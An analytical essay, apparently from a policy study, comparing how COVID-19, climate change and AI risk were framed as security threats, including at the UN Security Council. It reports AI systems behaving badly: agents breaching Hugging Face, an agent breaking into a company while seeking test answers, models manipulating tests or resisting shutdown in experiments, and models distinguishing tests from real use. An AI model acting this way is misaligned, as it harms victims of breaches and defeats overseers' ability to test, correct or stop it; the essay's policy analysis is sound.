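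In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the evidence favoured an animal origin for COVID-19. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records the group requested. American intelligence agencies are split. The CIA favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence, and the White House has presented this as the true origin since April 2025. China denies that the virus came from a laboratory. The published science leans towards an origin at a market in Wuhan, but the question was still open in late 2026 and may never be settled.

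Both explanations describe accidents. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how the pandemic began, but agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. The remaining dispute is about what caused the pandemic and who is answerable for it, and the second question can be decided without the first. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri more than $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the pandemic. China took no part in the case, and an appeals court had already thrown out the claims about how the outbreak began. Lockdowns didn't depend on either question, because hospital wards fill up in the same way wherever the virus came from.

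### Developer, user, model or rival

Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they usually keep some record of how people use them. This makes an AI incident far easier to trace than a tonne of carbon dioxide, as OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face showed. But even when people know which system did the damage, they can blame the company that built it, the user who gave it a task, the model itself, or a foreign government they suspect of involvement.

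Researchers who classify AI risks distinguish who acted from whether the harm was intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven dimensions, including "entity" (humans, AI or a combination) and "intent". The AI Risk Repository, a database of published risks that MIT researchers maintain, makes the same distinction.

| | Someone or something meant the harm | Nobody meant the harm |
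|---|---|---|
| A human acts | An attacker uses a model to shut down a water supply | An engineer connects a test to the internet by mistake |
| An AI system acts | A system resists its operators in order to pursue a goal of its own | An agent breaks into a company while looking for test answers |

Whether an AI system could itself intend harm is contested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which models manipulated their tests or resisted shutdown. Critics respond that researchers had set up artificial situations that invited such behaviour, and that a model that can scheme under those conditions may not do so unprompted.

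The dispute matters politically because security officials often define a threat as intent multiplied by capability, a rule of thumb that the same report discusses. Taken literally, the rule gives climate change a score of zero because the climate has no intent. An AI system that might escape control could count as a mere product or as an enemy in its own right, depending on whether officials think a machine can intend anything. Chin avoids the problem by using the term "risk pathway modeling" instead of the more usual "threat modeling", on the grounds that some AI risks have no clear threat actor.

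Lawyers can do little with a machine that is at fault, so they look for a person or company responsible for it. The European Union's revised product liability law, which member states must have in force by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a case is so technical that a victim could hardly prove that a defect caused the damage, a court may presume that it did. This makes it easier to hold a company liable, and the victim does not have to prove intent. The law is less useful when many agents from several companies interact, because there may be no single product to blame.

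### An AI-assisted pathogen

Chin classifies the misuse of AI to make a pathogen as intentional and human, with a direct path from the misuse to the harm. This correctly describes how the harm comes about, but investigators would start with patients in hospital and have to work back to the misuse, so the case is less simple than it first looks.

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears in a large port. A man with some training in biology made and released it, with help from an AI model on the parts he could not manage alone. Investigators would first have to realise that the outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and the truth came out a year later only because the guru accused his own followers.

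Finding the person responsible for an attack can take years. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. In the early weeks, some politicians and journalists pointed to Iraq. The FBI spent years pursuing the wrong scientist and did not name the one it finally held responsible until 2008.

The AI's role may be hard to establish. If the man used a company's online service, the company might have a record of his questions. But it might have deleted the record or never noticed that the questions were dangerous, and it would have an obvious motive to keep quiet. If he ran a freely downloadable model on his own computer, no company would have a record. In either case, the model's supplier could argue that he would have succeeded without it by using textbooks.

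Suppose, fairly generously, that investigators have a 60% chance of recognising the release as deliberate. If they do, they have a 50% chance of finding the man, then a 70% chance of identifying the model, and then a 50% chance of showing that it made a real difference. The chance that anyone ever establishes AI's part in the pandemic is then about 10%. These numbers are invented, and a confession or an alert from the AI company could make several steps unnecessary. Otherwise, a failure at any step would leave AI out of the official account.

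Meanwhile, people would look for someone to blame. If the port had a virology laboratory, or was in a country that others already distrusted, they would probably blame someone within days. They might never suspect the man who intended the harm.

### Which precedent fits

AI harms vary in how easily they can be traced to a cause, so neither climate change nor pandemics is a close match. A break-in by a company's own agent is easier to trace than a heatwave or a pandemic, and is more like an oil spill from a known tanker. An AI-assisted pandemic would be as hard to trace as COVID-19, and probably harder. Slow harms such as job losses resemble climate change before attribution science developed. Nobody can yet say how many of the missing white-collar jobs are due to AI, let alone which company's models are responsible.

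AI is much closer to climate change than to pandemics in who can be held responsible. In both cases, a few large producers sell something useful to hundreds of millions of customers, know that it carries risks, and can argue that the customers decide what to do with it. These producers are also rich enough to be worth suing, whereas a pandemic that starts with an infected bat has no producer to sue.

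On the question of intent, AI risk resembles COVID-19 more than climate change. Most AI harms so far were not caused by an enemy, but governments already see AI as a contest with a rival, much as they already distrusted each other when the virus appeared. Unlike in the two earlier cases, officials could also come to see the threat itself as an enemy, because a machine that plans and conceals is easier to imagine as one than a gas or a virus. If they do, emergency measures against the technology itself become more likely. Until then, a foreign enemy is the easiest to name, and measures against it would not necessarily make anyone's AI safer.

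## What experts can and cannot do

Governments can name a foreign enemy without asking a scientist, but they usually need experts to tell them that a threat exists when it comes from a gas, a virus or a piece of software. What happens next depends partly on what those experts have the authority to do. Their three possible roles are to establish that a danger exists and how large it is, to declare an emergency, and to prescribe measures. Declaring an emergency is a securitizing move by someone with the official standing to make one.

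In the island republic, marine engineers may be able to show that landslides are breaking the cable, but only the harbour master can close the nearby waters to shipping, and only parliament can pay for a second cable. Without a harbour master, the engineers can be right about the danger and still have nobody to raise the alarm.

| Role | Climate change | Pandemics | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the danger | Scientists, whose summaries governments approve | National health agencies and the World Health Organization (WHO) | International groups of scientists, outside testers and the AI companies |
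| Declaring an international emergency | Nobody with legal authority | The head of the WHO | Nobody with legal authority |
| Prescribing measures | Governments, through negotiation | Governments, on advice from health experts | Governments, and companies for themselves |

### Climate scientists and the governments that approve their findings

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It does no research of its own. Its 195 member governments agree on the outline of each report and help nominate the authors, who assess published research. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew about 78,000 comments.

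In the last and most unusual step, government delegates meet the authors, often for a week or more, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates must agree on every sentence, and the authors can refuse any wording that the full report doesn't support. So governments can cut or soften a finding but can't replace it with a false one. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some governments feared would count against them in treaty negotiations.

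In return, governments find it hard to dispute the findings later. The findings have also become more certain. In 2001 the IPCC judged it "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66%, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 it put the probability that human influence as a whole had done so at 95%, and in 2021 it called the human influence on warming "unequivocal". Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose by more than 40% over those two decades.

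This consensus brought no emergency action partly because the IPCC holds only the first role. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and no international body can declare a climate emergency with legal effect. The IPCC came closest to raising an alarm in October 2018, when it reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030. Newspapers presented this as a twelve-year deadline. In May 2019, the British Parliament declared a climate emergency, but its motion gave the government no new powers.

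A body with the power to declare an emergency might not have made much difference, because governments were mostly arguing about who should cut emissions and who should pay. Scientists had established what was causing the warming, but that did not settle either question. Governments had all approved the summary of the 2018 report, yet two months later, at the UN climate talks, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. Governments signed the ozone treaty with less scientific certainty, because protecting the ozone layer was much cheaper.

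### How the WHO declares an emergency

Of the three fields, only health has an international official who can declare an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, the WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries by spreading across borders, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The director-general consults a committee of outside specialists and the country where the outbreak is, but makes the final decision alone.

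The World Health Organization's emergency committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020. It was split almost evenly over whether to advise declaring an emergency, so Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus waited. The committee met again a week later and advised him to declare one.

| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, with about 100 known cases outside China |
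| 31 January | The United States announces a ban on most foreign travellers who have recently been in China, although the WHO has advised against travel restrictions |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March | The WHO first describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| 14–17 March | Spain and then France order people to stay at home |
| 23 March | Britain announces a lockdown |

Italy locked down 39 days after the WHO's emergency declaration, and Britain 53 days after it. A panel that reviewed the international response later called February 2020 a "lost month". The declaration did not trigger the lockdowns by itself. The word "pandemic" did not trigger Italy's either, because Italy acted two days before the WHO used it. The WHO also declared polio an international emergency in 2014, and eleven years later that declaration was still in force and had not led to any national lockdown.

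*Securitization of COVID-19 as a Security Norm* (2022) helps explain the gap. The WHO persuaded governments that the virus threatened international security, but it could only recommend measures, so governments relied heavily on their own experts and responded in very different ways. On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody did anything to slow the virus, and Britain locked down a week later. Sweden's public health agency preferred mostly voluntary measures. By October, rival groups of scientists who agreed that the virus was dangerous were collecting signatures for and against lifting restrictions on people at low risk.

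Governments amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the existing one. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely, or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires rapid international action. In 2020 the word "pandemic" had no such legal meaning. The WHO still can't order lockdowns. The United States rejected the amendments and has since left the organisation.

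### Two scientific bodies for AI

Governments have moved quickly to have experts assess AI safety. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park led to a series of scientific reports, the second of which is Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, but the writers had full discretion over the text. This allows them to publish a new edition each year, whereas the IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports. The disadvantage is that no government has committed itself to the findings.

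The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. It reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, although the systems were improving in relevant areas. The evidence dated from before December 2025, and that judgement looked less secure by the summer.

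In 2024, UN advisers called for a group of AI experts modelled on the IPCC (The Star, *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn*, 2024). The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can say little about the rivalry that many governments worry about most.

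The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems were lacking. It also acknowledged gaps in what researchers know. For example, they have shown that AI lowers the expertise needed to create a biological agent, but they poorly understand how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. The panel describes the report as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in full.

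The panel's September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examined the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. The brief concluded that stopping these agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments but did not recommend any.

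The two bodies also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as an AI system operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel requires only that people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop the system. If operators managed to stop a system nine times out of ten, the panel might call that a loss of control, but Bengio and colleagues would not. The IPCC and the WHO also argue over definitions, but they have had decades to settle the main ones.

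In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel's brief treats a company's failure as a property of its models. They argue that harmful shortcuts were predictable because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. They also criticise the panel for describing the agents in human terms, such as suggesting that some "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group. They argue that holding companies liable would give governments a reason to act without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe.

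This criticism is partly unfair, since the panel's own announcement gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Liability is also a poor remedy for damage too large for any company to pay for. But the critics are right that the panel can favour some measures over others by how it describes a danger, even though it makes no recommendations. If the problem is how companies train models, the natural response is more safety research, but if it is how they run their tests, a court or an inspector may be enough.

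Neither body can declare an AI emergency, and no one else has clear international authority to do so. In September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His statement carried weight but had no legal effect. Anthropic raised a more formal alarm when it announced that it had met a threshold for accelerated progress, but the company had written that threshold itself and decided alone that it had met it.

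National governments can still act when no international body has declared an emergency. In 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early release of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while officials assessed its capabilities. It had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking abilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

### What AI experts disagree about

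Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet, but AI experts have no comparable agreement about catastrophic risk. In the largest survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 of them in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for most versions of the question, and a majority thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

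The 5% estimate of the chance of extinction is better understood as a summary of guesses than as a measurement, though a risk that high would be extraordinary. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on society. According to the UN panel's brief, some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

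Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the reasoning that leads the system in Bostrom's paperclip story to seek ever more resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, so expert opinion may have changed since.

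Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think the academic case for existential risk is weaker than its prominence suggests. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 items, which fell to 81 after they removed duplicates and papers that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper to see how it defined AI and estimated probabilities, and what it assumed about the world in which AI would develop.

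Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, and that a considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states without showing how a machine could acquire them. Numerical estimates were common and made speculation look precise. Almost none considered practical constraints such as chips, infrastructure or who owns the technology. They conclude that such scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

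The criticism of false precision is convincing. Several of the papers relied on a survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061, but when Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, the date was 2047. A forecast that moves fourteen years between surveys can't support a detailed timetable. The papers' neglect of economics and politics is also a weakness, although more recent work, such as that of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, pays much more attention to institutions.

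The review is less persuasive as evidence that the danger is implausible, because a conclusion can be true even when the arguments for it are bad. Its search also ended before the incidents of 2026 and covered only two databases, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that it missed some views. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need to be conscious, so worrying about them does not require the assumption that the review criticises most.

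Unlike the scientists who argued about lockdowns, AI experts disagree about the size of the danger as well as about what to do. A government can therefore find a respected expert to support it whether it wants to declare an emergency or to wait on the grounds that the danger is exaggerated.

### When the warning comes from the company

The companies that profited from causing climate change mostly played down the danger. Exxon publicly cast doubt on climate science for years after its own scientists had forecast the warming. Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have often warned about the dangers of AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...".

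The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. The omission may mean little, since "such as" leaves room for other risks, but the choice of comparisons suited the companies. Pandemics and nuclear war suggest a danger that governments should manage. A comparison with climate change would have invited people to liken the signatories to oil companies. The statement also committed the signatories to nothing, but it reached politicians quickly. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated its warning to the European Parliament that September.

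Critics suspect that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI. Bareis and colleagues argue that talk of AI escaping control attracts attention and raises the value of the companies developing it. It may also draw attention away from harms those companies are already causing. Tucker and colleagues think companies turn their safety failures into advertising by presenting poor testing as proof that their models are powerful.

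In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", although Anthropic's leaders had signed the Center's earlier statement. The Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories included safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

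The complaint that Anthropic's actions contradict its warnings is serious, but the warnings could still be true, just as a smoker can be right that smoking kills. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who worry about safety should be among those leading the field. It may sincerely believe this, but the argument is also very convenient, because it lets a company become more alarmed without slowing down.

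Public warnings can also lead to lawsuits. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Whatever the lawsuit's merits, AI companies face a difficulty that health experts don't. A WHO committee can recommend that every country take the same measure, but competing companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law.

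The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that people inside the companies know the most. Only OpenAI could say whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. Outsiders could not have measured the speed of Anthropic's research without the internal data that METR saw. Some warnings also come from people who had something to lose by giving them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

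A rough calculation shows why such sacrifices matter. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models are seriously dangerous. The company's leaders would be 80% likely to warn the public if the models were dangerous, but also 60% likely to do so if they weren't, because alarm attracts investors. Hearing the warning should raise the official's estimate only to 25%. Suppose instead that an employee gives up a fortune to issue the same warning, which would be 40% likely if the models were dangerous and 10% likely if they weren't. The estimate should then rise from 20% to 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a self-interested warning is still weak evidence.

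People inside AI companies are better placed than outsiders to describe what their models did, but not to decide how much risk the public should accept or which laws would reduce it. Outsiders can check those descriptions if they have access to the records. A company's warning is therefore a better reason to inspect the company than to adopt the measures it proposes.

Inspection is the weakest part of the arrangements for AI. In January 2020 the WHO depended heavily on what China chose to report, but other countries could test for the virus themselves once it reached them. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide without relying on oil companies for data. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel has no power to demand a company's records.

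## When securitization succeeds: disease, climate and AI at the Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind countries that never agreed to a measure, which almost no other international body can do. It could in principle order every government to obtain company records that the UN's scientific panel on AI cannot demand. Governments have brought disease, climate change and AI to the Council, so its history shows how one audience responded to similar claims about all three.

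The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it. A presidential statement carries less weight and needs the agreement of all fifteen members. Holding a meeting is much easier, because the presidency rotates every month and whoever has it can usually choose a theme. A government can therefore raise a danger at the Council several times without getting anything adopted.

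Article 39 of the UN Charter is close to a legal form of securitization. It lets the Council determine that something is a "threat to the peace", and the Council can then order sanctions, military action or other binding measures. In 2004, for example, it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council has never ordered binding measures of this kind against a disease, climate change or AI.

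| | HIV/AIDS | COVID-19 | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | January 2000 | April 2020 | April 2007 | July 2023 |
| Formal outputs | Resolution 1308 (2000) and a follow-up in 2011 | Resolution 2532 (2020) and one on vaccines in 2021 | A presidential statement (2011) and passages in resolutions on particular conflicts | No resolution on AI risk |
| Main objections | Health belongs to other UN bodies | The United States would not accept any mention of the WHO | Climate belongs in the UN climate talks | The United States rejects global governance, and Russia wants controls set nationally |
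| Measures that followed | HIV training and voluntary testing for peacekeepers | Few lasting ceasefires | Risk assessments and some specialist staff | None from the Council |

### Peacekeepers, ceasefires and lockdowns

The United States held the Security Council's presidency in January 2000 and used it to put AIDS in Africa on the agenda. Vice President Al Gore chaired the meeting, the Council's first on a health issue. He argued that AIDS was a security crisis because it was destroying the institutions that hold societies together, including armies. Six months later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1308, which warned that the pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security".

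The measures in the resolution were much narrower than the warning and mostly concerned UN peacekeepers, who could catch HIV on a mission or spread it. The Council asked the Secretary-General to improve their training in prevention, and encouraged the countries that sent them to offer voluntary, confidential testing and counselling. UN missions then appointed HIV advisers and trained their troops.

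This counts as a success under the working definition because protective measures followed, though they protected a small group. Much more money for treatment came soon afterwards from a new global fund in 2002 and an American programme in 2003. Falling drug prices and years of campaigning by patients helped bring this about, and the Council's attention may have too, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Researchers later found little evidence for the prediction that AIDS would make armies and states collapse, so part of the security argument was probably wrong, even though the move helped to protect people.

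The Council went further over Ebola in September 2014. In Resolution 2177, which more than 130 countries co-sponsored, it determined that the outbreak was "a threat to international peace and security".

The Council was slow to respond to COVID-19. On 23 March 2020, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a global ceasefire so that health workers could reach people. The Council did not discuss the pandemic until 9 April and did not support the ceasefire until 1 July, a hundred days after his appeal. By then, about half a million people were known to have died of COVID-19.

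The delay was mainly over whether the resolution, drafted by France and Tunisia, should mention the WHO. China wanted it to. The Trump administration, which accused the WHO of helping China hide the outbreak and had suspended its funding, refused any mention. In May, American diplomats also rejected a compromise that referred only to the UN's specialised health agencies. Resolution 2532, which the Council adopted unanimously, does not name the WHO.

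In the resolution, the Council demanded an immediate halt to fighting in the conflicts on its agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It exempted operations against the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Few armed groups complied for long, and new wars began that autumn over Nagorno-Karabakh and in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Although the audience formally accepted the threat, hardly anyone became safer as a result, so it is hard to call this a success.

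The extraordinary measures of 2020 were all national. When the Council first met about the virus, Italy had been in lockdown for a month and Britain for more than two weeks. The leaders in Baele and Thomson's "textbook case" already had the police and emergency laws they needed to act. Securitization can therefore fail at the Council without failing everywhere. But the Council's failure does show that governments which agree on a danger, and are already taking drastic steps at home, may still be unable to agree on a short text about it.

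### Climate change enters by the side door

Britain arranged the Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired it and argued that drought, flooding and migration would cause conflict. More than fifty countries spoke. Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, objected that the Council was encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. China's representative added that the Council lacked the expertise to deal with climate change and that too few countries had a seat on it. The Council adopted no text.

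Germany tried again in July 2011. When agreement seemed out of reach, the American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the Council's failure to act "pathetic". Later that day the members agreed on a cautious presidential statement, which expressed concern that climate change might "in the long run" aggravate existing threats to peace. It remains the Council's only formal statement on climate change as a general security problem.

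Ireland and Niger came closest to a climate resolution. Their draft asked the Secretary-General to include climate-related risks in the UN's strategies for preventing conflict, and to report on those risks within two years. It did not mention cutting emissions. The draft had 113 countries as co-sponsors. On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted for it, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Twelve votes would have been more than enough to adopt it without Russia's veto.

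Russia's ambassador argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one and distract the Council from the real causes of conflicts. India's objection was better founded. Its ambassador said that all countries have a voice in the UN climate talks, whereas the Council would let a few powers decide, including some that had caused much of the warming and had not paid poorer countries what they had promised. India was defending a forum in which it had more influence, and did not deny that climate change was dangerous.

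Nothing the Council has done on climate change since 2012 looks like an emergency measure, which supports Oels's verdict that securitization failed. But in the same essay she also described the "climatization" of security, in which security institutions apply their existing practices to climate change and adopt some from climate policy. Lucile Maertens, in *Climatizing the UN Security Council* (2021), found this happening at the Council even while its members disputed whether climate change belonged there.

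The process advanced through resolutions on particular conflicts. In March 2017 the Council adopted Resolution 2349 on the Lake Chad region, where the armed group Boko Haram was fighting four governments. In one paragraph, the Council recognised that climate change was contributing to instability through drought and food shortages, and called for better risk assessments. Over the next year and a half, it used similar wording in resolutions on Somalia, Mali and Darfur. The UN Secretariat set up a small climate security team in 2018, and the UN mission in Somalia later got a climate security adviser.

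A diplomat who would have vetoed a general statement about the climate could accept a paragraph about drought in one region, because it set little precedent. This fits Trombetta's reading of environmental security and is close to riskification.

Whether climatization succeeded depends on which danger it was meant to reduce. An adviser who helps officials plan for drought offers modest protection against the danger that drought will make a war in Somalia worse, but the Council has done nothing about warming itself. In the island republic, the adviser's equivalent would be a plan for coping without the internet, which is worth having but doesn't stop the cable from breaking.

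### Three years of meetings on AI

AI also reached the Council through Britain, which held the first formal meeting on it in July 2023. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the United States convened the second in December 2024. Members also organised informal sessions on subjects such as disinformation, and South Korea arranged a high-level debate in September 2025. According to the United Nations, Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, warned there of "super-powerful AI" and said the only way forward was "resilience", which is the language of riskification.

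By then, the American position had changed. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said in the same debate that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the end of the year, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* welcomes the statement, but it did not commit the Council's other eleven members.

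These meetings covered a wide range of subjects, including weapons, false information and development. France used its presidency in September 2026 to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The ministerial briefing, on 23 September, followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into several outside systems. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in computing, biology and chemistry. Many other leaders in New York that week also raised AI, which came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly, compared with five speeches four years earlier.

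Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke most bluntly. He told the Council the dangers were "real and imminent", and pointed to how AI agents had behaved that summer. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. He called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*).

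The heads of two leading AI companies largely agreed with him about the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could be a risk to all of humanity if managed poorly. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for loss of control (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that rivals had cooperated over powerful technologies before (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

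Bengio and the companies disagreed about who could act. The companies say that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down, so they want governments to step in. Bengio replied that the race was "not a law of nature" and came from the companies' own choices. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He is right that nobody forces a company to release a model. But if one company stopped alone, its rivals could carry on, so his point is more convincing about all the companies together than about any one of them.

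This was a macrosecuritizing move, made to the audience best placed to act on it. The speakers used the language of survival, but their requests for licences, tests and common standards were milder, and amounted to something close to riskification. Governments require the same things of airlines and drug companies, and none of them needs emergency powers.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the warning and said the Council could not ignore the companies "because they are right". Kratsios did not accept it, saying that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

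China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and for giving equal weight to development and safety. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he also warned against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and criticised unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Such models would spread the benefits of AI more widely, but they are hard to combine with Bengio's licences, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

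Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant, first of all, keeping it under human control, but that each country should decide on its own controls. Russia also wanted any dialogue to take place between governments and proceed by consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is one of the few accounts that include the Russian position. Britain also wants humans to control AI, but this agreement may mean little, because Britain wants a single set of global standards and Russia will accept only standards it has chosen for itself.

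The Council does not appear to have adopted any text at the meeting. Press accounts mention no resolution or presidential statement, and the Council can hold a briefing without adopting either.

On 24 November the Council returned to the subject in an open debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Guterres asked countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, shared methods of checking their risks, and independent oversight. But two of the three dangers he stressed were military AI and false information, and the third was an uncontrolled race between companies and countries (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He repeated his call for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future" (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). This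 debate does not seem to have led to a text on AI risk either.

The change of emphasis is understandable, since the Council knows armed conflict best. AI might follow the same path as climate change. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the September briefing, found that the Council has no regular access to technical advice on AI, struggles to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm, and hasn't worked out when such harm would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a new body or agenda item. The report therefore recommends adapting existing arrangements through regular briefings, more attention to AI in the Council's work on particular countries, and greater use of its expert groups.

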